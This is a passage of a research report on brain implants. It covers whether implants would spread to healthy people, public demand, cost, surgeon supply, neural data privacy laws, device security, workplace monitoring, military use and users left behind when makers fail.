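If a regulator let a company sell implants to healthy people, the company would still need customers, and each customer would need a surgeon and a way to pay. The histories of comparable devices give a rough idea of how likely it is that healthy people would then get implants, and how long that could take.

### Did earlier devices spread beyond patients?

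Cochlear implants have had the most time to spread. In Paris in 1957, André Djourno and Charles Eyriès put an electrode beside a deaf man's hearing nerve, and he learned to recognise a few simple words. The FDA approved the first commercial device for deaf adults in 1984 and extended approval to children in 1990. It has since loosened the criteria, and some people who are deaf in only one ear have qualified since 2019. People with normal hearing haven't adopted the implants, because they give much coarser sound than a working ear and inserting them often destroys remaining hearing. By most estimates, fewer than one in ten American adults who could benefit has one.

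Modern deep brain stimulation began in Grenoble in 1987, when Alim-Louis Benabid and Pierre Pollak used it to suppress tremor. After the FDA's first approval in 1997, doctors extended it to other conditions, including epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder, but not to healthy people. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a patient who asked for something like enhancement. The man had a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and he felt intensely happy at a higher voltage. He asked his doctors to turn the device up beyond what his treatment required, and they refused.

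Laser eye surgery spread much faster. Marguerite McDonald first used the laser to reshape a sighted eye in 1988, the FDA approved the treatment in 1995, and by 2000 American surgeons were treating about 1.4 million eyes a year. The military was interested early, and in 1996 Steven Schallhorn and colleagues reported a trial in 30 active-duty US Navy personnel. The customers were short-sighted but otherwise healthy, and glasses already corrected their sight. The treatment was intended for such people from the start, so it never had to move from patients to healthy consumers.

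Electric hearing aids went on sale around 1900. In 1977 the FDA required American buyers to have a medical examination or sign a waiver. Medicare doesn't normally pay for hearing aids, and a pair often cost more than $4,000. To bring prices down, Congress ordered the FDA in 2017 to let adults buy them without a prescription, and over-the-counter sales began in October 2022. The FDA's rule covers adults who think they have mild to moderate hearing loss. Birdwatchers and hunters with normal hearing could already buy sound amplifiers, which the FDA did not count as medical devices.

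| Device | First human use | US approval | Years between | Use by people without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 1957 | 1984 | 27 | None, 42 years after approval |
| Deep brain stimulator | 1987 | 1997 | 10 | No well-documented case, 29 years after approval |
| Laser eye surgery | 1988 | 1995 | 7 | Only people with poor sight, most of whom could wear glasses |
| Hearing aid | About 1900 | Sale without prescription from 2022 | About 120, or 45 since the 1977 rule | They buy amplifiers or earphones instead |

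Consumer brain stimulators needed neither surgery nor premarket review, but they still failed commercially. In 2015, Thync launched a $299 stimulator marketed as producing calm or energy, but it later dropped the consumer product and turned to treating psoriasis. Halo Neuroscience began selling a stimulating headset to athletes in 2016 but later stopped, and the Swedish company Flow Neuroscience bought it in 2021. Flow sells a headset for depression, which the FDA approved in December 2025. These businesses moved from healthy customers to patients, who have a stronger reason to buy and sometimes have insurance that pays.

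### What the delays suggest

The three surgical treatments took 7 to 27 years to get from first human use to American approval. Neuralink first operated on a person in January 2024, so the same range would mean approval for patients between 2031 and 2051. The trial schedules suggest approval between late 2030 and mid-2031, which would be about as fast as laser eye surgery. These comparisons depend on the starting point. The neurologist Phil Kennedy gave a paralysed patient a recording implant in 1996, and 30 years later no decoding implant has American approval. Counted from 1996, decoding implants have already taken longer than cochlear implants did.

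The delay between approval for patients and use by healthy people is harder to estimate, because it has not ended for either of the two devices that resemble brain implants most. Cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators have been on the American market for a combined 71 years without spreading to healthy people. If the chance of this were the same every year, the highest chance over ten years that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, would be:

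P_max = 1 − 0.05^(10/71) ≈ 34%

This limit is based on only two devices, whose makers never tried to sell them to healthy people. Neuralink says it wants to sell to healthy people, so the limit could be too low for Neuralink. It could also be too high if the makers of the older devices didn't try because they had nothing to sell to healthy people.

Laser eye surgery is probably a poor guide to demand for brain implants, though it is the most encouraging precedent. The operation takes minutes under anaesthetic eye drops and leaves nothing in the body that can break. Customers can measure the benefit on an eye chart within days and can stop wearing glasses. A brain implant would need charging, updating and eventually replacing, and a phone already largely provides the same benefit. Complications from an implant can also affect speech or movement, not just sight. Botox moved from patients to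 healthy people 13 years after its first approval, but it is a cheap injection that wears off within months.

### What people say they want

Americans are far more likely to approve of implants for patients than to want one themselves. For the best-known survey, *AI and Human Enhancement* (March 2022), Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults in the first week of November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Pew asked them about chips that might one day let people "far more quickly and accurately process information" (Pew Research Center, *Computer chips in human brains*).

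| Use of a brain implant | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting paralysed people move more | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Treating mental decline in old age | 64% | Not given | Not given |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |
| Having one yourself, to process information better | 20% | 78% | Not given |

The third row shows how much the framing matters. Casey Harrell's speech implant fits that row's description, but the public would probably respond more favourably if the question mentioned a man who could barely speak. No more than a third of any demographic group Pew examined wanted an implant for enhancement. Answers varied with religious commitment and sex, but age made little difference once Pew controlled for other factors. Most respondents (83%) wanted these implants tested to a stricter standard than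 medical devices.

News reports have exaggerated the demand. Vanian (2022) wrote in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* that six in ten Americans would consider an implant if they could turn it on and off. Pew had actually asked whether an off-switch would make widespread use "more acceptable", and 59% said it would. Both that 59% and the 53% who found implants more acceptable if they needed no surgery can include people who still oppose implants, but less strongly.

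When Pew asked a similar question in 2016, 32% wanted a chip and 66% did not, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Support seems to have fallen by 12 points in five years. Part of the drop may come from a change in wording, since the earlier question described a chip that would give people a "much improved" ability to concentrate.

The newest cross-country figures come from a YouGov survey of adults in 17 markets in February 2024, weeks after Neuralink's first human operation. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports that 20% would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology were sold commercially. The share was 11% in both the United States and Britain, 35% in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and 38% in India. The Indian sample was urban and the Indonesian one online, so both probably overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology. Fewer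 Americans said yes to YouGov than to Pew, even though YouGov asked only whether they would consider an implant, not whether they would want one. Pew had told its respondents that the implant would improve their minds, while YouGov's question, as Simeon describes it, mentioned no benefit.

In *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 adults in Britain about both medical use and enhancement. Most answered through a paid-survey website, so the sample doesn't represent the country. If they were completely paralysed, 632 people (78%) would consider an implant. Only 103 (13%) would consider one to improve their memory or attention, while 390 (48%) would consider a non-invasive device for that purpose. The published percentages for implants are lower, at 57% and 12%, because people could choose several answers and the team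 divided by the number of answers rather than the number of people. When asked what would put them off an implant, 595 people named the operation to insert it, 541 the cost and 518 the operation to remove it.

Almost two thirds of the British respondents had never heard of BCIs, so many were judging an idea they had just learned about. Learning about the technology does not necessarily make people want it. *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026) compared representative surveys of about 1,000 Swiss internet users in 2023 and 2025. The surveys covered both worn and implanted devices that augment the body. The share who had never heard of such devices fell from 75% to 67%, but the share who strongly intended to use one was 2.4% in 2023 and 2.0% in 2025, a difference within the margin of error.

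### From a survey answer to a purchase

People's stated interest in a brain implant is weak evidence that they will buy one. In 2007 Vicki Morwitz and colleagues compared purchase intentions with later sales and found that intentions predicted sales better for existing products than for new ones, and better over short periods than long ones. Consumer brain implants are both new and years from sale.

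The answers also depend on how much commitment the question asks for. In the 2023 Swiss survey, 6% could imagine having a chip implanted, according to the University of Zurich. Only 2.4% strongly intended to use any such device, including a worn one.

The number of people who have had a microchip put under their skin gives a rough check on what people say in surveys about implants. The chips are the size of a grain of rice, a piercer can inject one in seconds, and people in Sweden have used them to open doors and carry train tickets. By 2018 about 4,000 Swedes had one, or 0.04% of the population. In 2024 the German industry association Bitkom asked 1,140 people whether they could imagine having a microchip implanted, and heise online's *Bitkom survey* reports that 58% ruled it out. At most 42% were therefore open to the idea, about a thousand times the share of Swedes who had a chip.

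If the same ratio applied to the 11% of Americans who would consider a brain chip (about 30 million adults), about 30,000 would buy one. This comparison mixes two countries, and 82% of the Germans who were open to a chip would have it to treat a serious illness. A brain implant might also become far more useful than a chip that opens doors. But the calculation shows that the market could be very small even if tens of millions of people say they would consider an implant.

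Early buyers may not resemble the people who express interest in surveys. Frascaria, Jaramillo-Dent and Latzer (2026), in *Adoption of Human Augmentation Technologies for Non-Medical Applications*, reviewed 61 studies and found that current users of augmentation devices were often highly educated and saw the technology as a way to advance human evolution. People who were only considering it worried more about access, unclear rules and ethics. A company could therefore learn little about other potential buyers from selling its first few hundred implants to enthusiasts.

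Interest is higher when there is no surgery. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 39% of 500 American consumers were interested in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% in devices controlled by thought, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* in November 2026. The firm invests in technology start-ups, so it has a reason to present the market as large. EconoTimes also changed "expressed interest" to "would use" in its headline.

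### The price and who pays it

A buyer has to pay for the device, the operation and years of follow-up. In the United States, a cochlear implant or deep brain stimulator typically costs tens of thousands of dollars including surgery. Neuralink told investors it expected $50,000 per operation, which is in the same range. If its implant lasted ten years, that would be $5,000 a year before follow-up. By comparison, Meta's glasses and wristband cost $799.

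Follow-up includes software updates, repairs, replacement parts and sometimes removal. Tim Denison of Oxford University told a National Academies workshop that people planning new neurotechnology often overlook economics and whether a treatment fits a clinic's routine, according to Neurotech Reports' *Neurotech Pioneers Interact with Public at National Academies BCI Workshop* (2022). Second Sight, which made the best-known retinal implant, ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in 2020, leaving its users with little technical support. A healthy buyer of a brain implant would also depend on the maker's survival.

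Patients hope that insurers will pay. Medicare doesn't cover implanted BCIs, and GAO notes that private insurers may look to Medicare's decisions when making their own. Coverage can come years after approval, as with deep brain stimulation, for which Medicare adopted a national coverage policy in 2003, six years after the FDA's first approval. In April 2026 the FDA and Medicare's administrators announced RAPID, a programme that brings Medicare's experts into the FDA review early so that one set of evidence can serve both decisions. NSCEB reports that this could cut the wait between approval and national coverage from about a year to two months. Its staff want the programme to include BCIs explicitly.

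RAPID could therefore bring Neuralink's implant to paying patients about ten months sooner. Many participants in the company's pivotal trial may already have Medicare, because people with ALS are exempt from the two-year wait that applies to most other disabled Americans. Healthy people would get no direct help, because by law Medicare pays only for what is "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat an illness or injury, and private insurers generally don't cover enhancement either.

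Coverage for patients could still lower the price for healthy people. Besides attracting the investment that GAO expects, it would increase sales and so spread the fixed costs:

price needed to break even = F / N + c

If development and trials cost $1 billion and each device costs $30,000 to make and implant, a company that sells 20,000 implants needs $80,000 for each to break even. With 200,000 sales, it needs $35,000. If insurers pay for enough patients to recover the $1 billion, healthy buyers only have to cover the $30,000.

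Insurance also reduces the pressure to cut prices, which weakens the argument. Medicare has covered cochlear implants since 1986, and they remain expensive. Customers usually pay for laser eye surgery themselves, and its price, roughly $2,000 to $3,000 an eye, has risen more slowly than inflation. A company that charged insurers $50,000 and healthy customers $35,000 for the same implant would also have to explain the difference to the insurers.

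Chinese authorities have begun to set fees for implant surgery. In 2025 Hubei province fixed the charge for implanting an invasive BCI at 6,552 yuan, about $900, and for removing one at 3,139 yuan. These fees cover the surgeons' work but not the device. If the surgery stays this cheap, the total price will depend mostly on what the maker charges for the device.

### How many surgeons would a large market need?

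A large market would need operations indefinitely, because implants wear out. Once the number of users is stable:

operations a year = users / lifetime of the implant in years

The table assumes that an implant lasts ten years, that the United States has 270 million adults, and that a surgeon does two operations a day on 200 days a year.

| Share of US adults with an implant | Users | Operations a year | Full-time surgeons needed |
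|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 270,000 | 27,000 | 68 |
| 1% | 2.7 million | 270,000 | 675 |
| 10% | 27 million | 2.7 million | 6,750 |
| 90%, like smartphones | 243 million | 24.3 million | About 61,000 |

The United States has roughly 3,700 practising board-certified neurosurgeons, and the world has about 50,000. If 1% of American adults had implants, the operations would occupy 18% of the country's neurosurgeons full-time, and if 10% had them, the country would need almost twice as many neurosurgeons as it has. If implants were as common as smartphones in the United States, the country would need more neurosurgeons than exist worldwide. Michael Dewan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 13.8 million people a year need neurosurgery for all other reasons, a little more than half of the 24.3 million implant operations in the last row.

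Building up the market would take more operations than maintaining it. Reaching 1% of adults in five years would take 540,000 operations a year, about 75 times the average annual number of operations for stimulating implants worldwide since 1997. Hospitals could not train new staff quickly, because American neurosurgeons train for seven years after medical school and US programmes admit only about 240 people a year.

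Automation could cut the number of surgeons needed to give 10% of adults an implant from 6,750 to about 1,350, if a robot did most of the work and one surgeon could supervise ten operations a day. The 2.7 million operations would still need operating rooms, nurses, brain scans and, unless the patient stayed awake, anaesthetists. Neurosurgeons would also have to treat the complications.

More doctors would be available to place implants that go in through a vein. American heart specialists already place stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, in more than half a million procedures a year, using catheters much as Synchron's doctors do. Some of them could probably learn to place a brain implant, though they would need extra training to work in brain vessels. Synchron's method may therefore suit a mass market better than Neuralink's, even though its implant, with 16 electrodes, can do less.

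## What effects on society do forecasters expect?

Some of the social effects that forecasters expect from implants could occur without a mass market, and some without surgery. GAO lists ten implications of implants for augmentation: ethical issues, data privacy, malfunctions, security, radio interference in buildings, a link between insurance coverage and further development, higher productivity, device safety, the difficulty of checking companies' claims, and whether regulators have the tools and expertise they need. Headbands and wristbands already raise several of these issues, and patients with implants have encountered others, so their experience can help test the predictions.

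### What can neural data reveal?

GAO expects that, without clear privacy policies, neural data could let organisations infer a user's emotions, attention and thoughts. How much they could infer depends on the sensor.

A cheap headset reveals a little. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed images such as bank cards and digits to 28 people wearing an Emotiv EEG headset. About 300 milliseconds after a person sees an image that means something to them, their brain tends to produce a characteristic wave, and software used this to guess private information. The recordings reduced the uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. With N equally likely answers, the uncertainty in bits is:

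H = log₂(N)

One random digit of a PIN has 3.3 bits of entropy. Removing 40% leaves about 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four digits instead of ten. The volunteers also had to watch the images attentively, which a person could refuse to do.

Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that implants are becoming capable of reading human thoughts, and links to an experiment that used an MRI scanner and no implant. In that 2023 experiment, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained a decoder on three people, who each listened to stories in the scanner for 16 hours. The decoder could then reproduce the gist of a new story that one of them heard or silently told. It failed on people whose scans the team had not used for training, and participants could defeat it by silently counting or naming animals.

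Implants come closest to reading private speech. The Stanford team that decoded imagined sentences in 2025 found that its system could sometimes pick up words participants did not intend to send, such as the numbers they used to count shapes on a screen. The team also tested a safeguard that starts decoding only after the user imagines an unusual phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

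Speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed about whether devices will be able to decode thoughts. Leigh Hochberg said that devices cannot decode "unconstrained thought" and that he did not expect them to in the foreseeable future. Michael Kahana's laboratory could often predict the category of a word that a patient was about to recall, and he thought devices would be able to decode a thought that was prominent in someone's mind. Hochberg replied that the memory test was a very constrained situation. Kahana's result is compatible with Hochberg's claim about current devices, because predicting which of a few categories a person has in mind is far easier than decoding an unconstrained thought.

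Hochberg was more worried about what the recordings already contain, such as messages meant for close family. Removing names may not protect the participants. Only 120 to 160 people have ever had a decoding implant, so a participant's age, diagnosis and hospital would often be enough to identify them.

Stored neural recordings could also reveal more over time. Cathy Kipp, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked KFF Health News what a company could read in five years from data collected today. Computer scientist Rajesh Rao told the National Academies workshop that deleting the data might not matter if an AI system had already learned the person's patterns.

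### Which laws protect neural data?

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. According to GAO, it does not cover data that companies collect outside the clinic for non-clinical reasons. HIPAA could therefore protect a signal from an implant in a hospital's files but not the same signal in a game company's files. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to fill the gap. Antonopoulos notes that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which can include the way a company collects, uses or shares neural data.

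In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain, reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. It found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits. The companies may do less with the data than their policies allow.

Pluribus News (2026) counts five state neural data laws, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont, and a sixth that Delaware's legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that most state efforts amend a consumer privacy law to classify neural data as sensitive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* compares the first four laws and discusses how broadly to define neural data. These definitions affect devices already on sale.

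| State and year | What counts as neural data | EEG headband | Muscle-reading wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, if a company uses the data to identify people | Only if used for identification | Only if used for identification |
| California, 2024 | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but no inferences from other data | Covered | Probably covered |
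| Montana, 2025 | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not its physical effects, such as movement | Covered | Unclear |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Activity of the central nervous system only | Covered | Not covered |

Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, sees the four states' laws as a shift away from privacy statutes that apply to any technology. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* finds that state bills differ on whether neural data are health, biometric, employment or consumer data. Enforcement also varies. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists proposals in Illinois and Vermont that would let individuals sue companies, which usually worries companies more than enforcement by a state regulator with a small staff.

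Chile went further and changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, brought the first important case after he bought an Emotiv headset and found that he could not export his own recordings without a paid licence, while the company kept them on its servers. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it stored the data without his name. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling protected one customer, who knew the law well, and did not ban such headsets.

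UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use by children and young people, and warns against monitoring workers' productivity or building profiles of them. The recommendation does not bind governments. Ashouri, Weh and colleagues note in *Neurotechnology through the lens of users* that it asks countries to write its principles into national law.

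Some scholars doubt that neural data need a category of their own. In 2023 Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera argued that brain data are less exceptional than advocates of new rights suggest, and that the law should look at how an organisation uses information and in what setting. Ordinary data can also be revealing. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers to distinguish Democrats from Republicans with 85% accuracy and gay from heterosexual men with 88%, far more accurately than any consumer headband can.

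In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) considers neural data laws necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He also criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, as Connecticut's does. His position fits the evidence best. A headband's "focus" score reveals less than a browsing history, so a law that protects only the score misses most of the problem. But neural data still needs protection, because speech implants can pick up words that a person never chose to express and that no browsing history would contain.

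### Interception, tampering and mistakes

If an implant sends data by radio, an attacker could intercept the signal and learn something about the user, or send false signals and change what the device does. GAO's example is an adversary who intercepts the signals of someone flying a military drone and takes control of the drone. Drones already have this kind of weakness because they depend on radio commands, but the implant would add another link to protect.

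Tampering matters most for devices that stimulate, which patients already have. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues examined a widely used neurostimulator and found that its radio messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, so the device could not reliably distinguish a doctor's command from anyone else's. Heart devices have had similar faults, and in 2017 the FDA announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. No one has confirmed a case of a criminal harming a patient by attacking an implant, perhaps because an attacker usually has to be close and has little to gain.

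In *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a RAND study of possible military uses, Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) warn that an enemy might one day send false commands to a soldier's motor cortex, though they accept that this would be difficult in the near term. Researchers cannot yet write detailed information into the brain, so an attacker is much more likely to switch off a treatment, cause a muscle twitch or make the user feel unwell than to plant an idea.

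Encryption is the obvious defence, and GAO warns that it could delay the sense of touch that some implants provide. The delay is probably small. Common methods encrypt 128 bits at a time, which at a million bits per second is 0.13 milliseconds' worth of data. The decoders in current trials work in slices of 10 to 20 milliseconds. The cost in power is:

power = data rate × energy per bit

A dedicated encryption circuit needs roughly 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, so encrypting a million bits per second would take about 10 microwatts. The radio would use at least 100 times as much. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Running encryption as software on a general-purpose chip would take far more power, which matters because a hot implant can damage tissue.

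The keys are harder to manage. If a user arrives at a hospital unconscious, the doctors need immediate access to the stimulator, but attackers could also use any access method open to those doctors. The device also has to accept security updates for ten years or more, long after its designers may have left the company.

Implants can also cause harm without an attacker. GAO lists radio interference as a risk because many implants in one building would have to share radio frequencies with phones and other equipment. Makers of deep brain stimulators already warn patients about theft detectors and other strong magnetic fields, which could switch some older models on or off.

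Decoder mistakes raise the question of who is responsible. In *Just Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology consultant Carmen Fontana asks what would happen if someone merely imagined saying something harmful and the device said it. At the workshop, Hochberg also asked who is to blame when a device malfunctions. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, said there that courts typically discount the defence that a brain condition affected a defendant's behaviour. A log of the original signals would strengthen the case of a user whose implant produced a fluent threat, but it would also be a privacy risk.

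### Monitoring at work

GAO suggests that an employer could use neural data to penalise inefficient workers, or to detect emotions and use them to justify dismissals or refuse promotions. Employers would not need implants for this. According to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), brain sensors paired with algorithms can predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break. Binnendijk and colleagues reported in 2020 that devices for monitoring performance and emotional spikes were increasingly common in Chinese factories, public transport, state-owned companies and the armed forces. In Australia, SmartCap has sold EEG headwear that warns mining truck drivers when they are getting drowsy.

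Drowsiness is the best case for monitoring, because a tired truck driver can kill someone. Even then, the purpose of an alarm determines how accurate it has to be. Let s be the share of drowsy periods that the device detects, c the share of alert periods that it correctly ignores, and b the share of all periods in which the driver is drowsy:

share of alarms that are correct = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

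If a device detects drowsiness 90% of the time when it is present, correctly identifies alertness 90% of the time, and the driver is drowsy 5% of the time, only 32% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable when an alarm leads to a short break, but if it leads to a warning letter, about two out of three letters would be undeserved. Measures of emotion or effort have a further weakness, because nobody has established what a good worker's brain activity should look like.

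The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026), the most specific American law on the subject, prohibits employers, with some exceptions, from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or recognise a person's emotions. The governor signed it on 30 September (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). According to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*, the law covers public and private employers and includes the peripheral nervous system, so a muscle-reading wristband probably falls under it. Because it also bans emotion recognition, an employer can't avoid it by replacing a brain-sensing headband with a camera that reads emotions. This provides some of the broader protection Solove wants.

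The argument for the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), is that people should not have to trade their privacy for a job. Employers objected, and California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says the law severely restrains tools for workplace safety and management. HR Dive reports that employers may still use surveillance tools for safety, which weakens the objection. It is not yet clear whether that would cover an EEG cap for drowsy drivers.

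The two employers' groups also disagree about whether workers can sue under the law. The Farm Bureau says they can, while the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says that amendments in a Senate committee removed that right. The hospital association's account is more likely to be correct because it names the stage at which the change happened. If it is correct, workers would depend on the state's Labor Commissioner to enforce the law.

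### Pressure to keep up, and unequal access

Ashouri and colleagues warn that neurotechnology for self-improvement could create pressure to optimise body and mind constantly. They add that people without enhancements might one day count as disabled. The pressure can arise even if nobody forces anyone to do anything. Suppose two equally good workers compete for a promotion worth $200,000, and an implant would raise one worker's chance from 50% to 60%. The expected gain is:

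0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000

At $50,000, neither worker should buy the implant for this reason. At $10,000, each has a reason to buy it whatever the other does. If both buy it, each is back at 50% and has paid $10,000. Society would still gain if the implant made both more productive, which is one of the implications GAO lists. This kind of pressure arises only if the device works and is fairly cheap, and no current implant meets either condition for a healthy person.

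Prescription stimulants show how people behave when an enhancer is cheap. In a 2005 study of about 11,000 students at 119 American colleges, Sean McCabe and colleagues found that around 4% had used stimulants without a prescription in the past year. The share ranged from zero to 25% across colleges and was higher where admission was more competitive. A 2015 review by Kari Benson and colleagues put misuse among students at 17%. The same year, the German health insurer DAK estimated that 6.7% of employees had at some point taken prescription drugs to perform better or cope with stress at work.

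Stimulants seem to help less than users believe. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to solve difficult packing problems. On the drugs, people tried harder but the quality of their effort fell. People may therefore use neural devices even if the evidence of a benefit is weak. But most students and workers do not take stimulants, even though a pill costs little and wears off within a day. Stimulants are more like headsets than implants, which are expensive and hard to reverse, so the comparison suggests that far fewer people would feel compelled to get an implant.

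Organisers of sport, exams and games have some experience with enhancers.

- **Sport.** The World Anti-Doping Agency can ban a method that meets two of three criteria: it may improve performance, it may harm health, or it violates the spirit of sport. Its list has not included brain stimulation, and American ski jumpers trained with Halo's headset in 2016. A ban would be hard to enforce, because scalp stimulation leaves no known trace that a test could find. An implant would show up on a scan.
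- **Exams.** In 2011 Duke University began to treat the unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating, but it had no practical way to catch most users. Implants pose a different problem, because patients cannot take them out at the door. Some cochlear implants can already stream sound from a phone, so an invigilator may have to check the phone instead of the person.
- **Games.** In 2015, after a professional Counter-Strike player said that his team had used the stimulant Adderall, the tournament organiser ESL introduced drug tests. Chess players may not bring unapproved electronic devices into the playing area. Both kinds of rule could extend to implants, which would remove much of the competitive edge that GAO describes, at least in official tournaments.

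Disabled competitors need a different rule. In 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that the sprinter Blake Leeper could not race against non-disabled athletes on his prosthetic legs because they made him taller, and so faster, than he would have been without his disability. The same principle would let a paralysed player compete with an implant that brings them up to other players' level but no further. This would be hard to apply, since nobody knows how fast a paralysed player would have been without the paralysis.

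If an implant gave a large advantage, its price would decide who got it. At $50,000, the first buyers would be wealthy, and they would have a head start even if the price later fell. Other expensive technologies, such as mobile phones, did become common, but implants require surgery. For now, unequal access is a more pressing issue for patients than for consumers, and some inequality is already visible in cheap devices. Speakers at the National Academies workshop noted that EEG electrodes are difficult to attach over kinky hair. Fontana points out that developers often build decoding software from the brain signals of younger adults, which can make it less accurate for older people.

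### Soldiers, consent and the rivalry with China

Binnendijk and colleagues tested the military appeal of neural interfaces with a one-day game in July 2018. Officers and technical experts received poker chips representing seven imagined tools and assigned them to tasks in two missions, clearing a building and evacuating a casualty after an ambush. They most often chose tools for making decisions with machines, for directly controlling drones and other systems, and for improving strength or senses. They rarely chose cognitive enhancement or faster training, perhaps because the missions were short.

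The players assumed that every tool worked, so the game shows which tools soldiers might want, not which are feasible. Some noted that an ordinary radio would do just as well for simple messages. Tim Marler, who co-wrote the study, later told Communications of the ACM that putting a chip in someone's head to help them fly a drone is risky, and that he saw no need to implant one in an ordinary person.

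A soldier's consent is harder to rely on than a civilian's, because the person offering the implant may also control the soldier's career. The US Air Force faced this problem when it gave pilots the stimulant dextroamphetamine to keep them awake on long missions. Taking the pills was officially voluntary, but a commander could judge a pilot who refused them unfit for the mission. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest giving soldiers a way to object outside the chain of command. They also doubt that many soldiers would volunteer for a mission that permanently ended their privacy.

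Implants could also change relations within a military unit. If generals could see each soldier's fear or fatigue, they might overrule the squad leader who knows the soldiers personally. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and the RAND study discusses whether refusing would be harder if the order came through a brain implant, a scenario it describes as unlikely even in the medium term.

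When a soldier with an implant leaves the forces, the military would have to remove the device, switch it off or support it for decades. Removal would require another operation. Switching it off would take away abilities the soldier is used to, and Binnendijk and colleagues expect this could cause psychological harm for which the US government would be responsible.

Some evidence from patients suggests that losing an implant can be distressing. In an Australian trial, NeuroVista's implant warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. When the company ran out of money, Rita Leggett had to have hers removed, although she and her husband had tried to keep it. She later told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues that she felt she had lost a part of herself. Tim Denison told the National Academies workshop that another participant experienced the implant as a foreign body,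 so soldiers' reactions to implants would probably differ too.

Rivalry between the United States and China could push both countries to accept these problems. NSCEB's staff argue that whoever leads in neural interfaces will gain an advantage in health, the economy and national security. The export controls that GAO suggests could also cover the sensors and encryption software used with implants, and import controls could keep compromised parts out of American devices. The Department of Commerce has held a conference on the subject. Export controls would have limited effect on China, which already has an approved implant of its own, and they could cut American companies off from foreign patients and partners.

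NSCEB's staff also want to treat brain data as a strategic resource for training AI, and worry that China has no privacy rules specific to neural data to slow it down. China's general privacy law does treat biometric and health data as sensitive, and the United States has no federal law on neural data either. The value of brain data for AI is also uncertain. Casey Harrell, who has produced more text with an implant than almost anyone, wrote about 2 million words in nearly two years. A large language model learns from 10 trillion words or more, so matching that would take:

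10 trillion / 2 million = 5 million people like Harrell

Brain recordings are clearly valuable for training better decoders, and they could have other value if they contain something that text does not, such as how people plan movements. NSCEB's staff recommend giving researchers a single point of access to biological data. The more useful such a database becomes for decoding, the more it could reveal about the people in it.

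### Companies that abandon their users

People with an implant depend on its maker for software, spare parts and advice, and cannot change supplier without another operation. Users of Second Sight's Argus II retinal implant experienced the effects of this dependence. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor worn on the body, which controlled 60 electrodes on the retina. The FDA approved the device in 2013, and it cost about $150,000 before surgery and training.

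Second Sight phased out the device in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that when the external processor of one user, Jeroen Perk, broke, the company could not replace it. Another user, Ross Doerr, needed an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, but his doctors could not get the information they needed from Second Sight. The failure of an external part worth a small fraction of the price could make the whole implant useless, while the part inside the body still complicated medical care.

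According to Ashouri and colleagues, users had almost no support until 2023, when a new company, Cortigent, took over the technology and raised hopes of spare parts and maintenance. Second Sight was not the only company to leave users without support. The table draws on a 2022 investigation by Liam Drew in Nature.

| Company | Implant | Users | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Sight | Retinal implant for blindness | About 350 | Phased out the device in 2019 |
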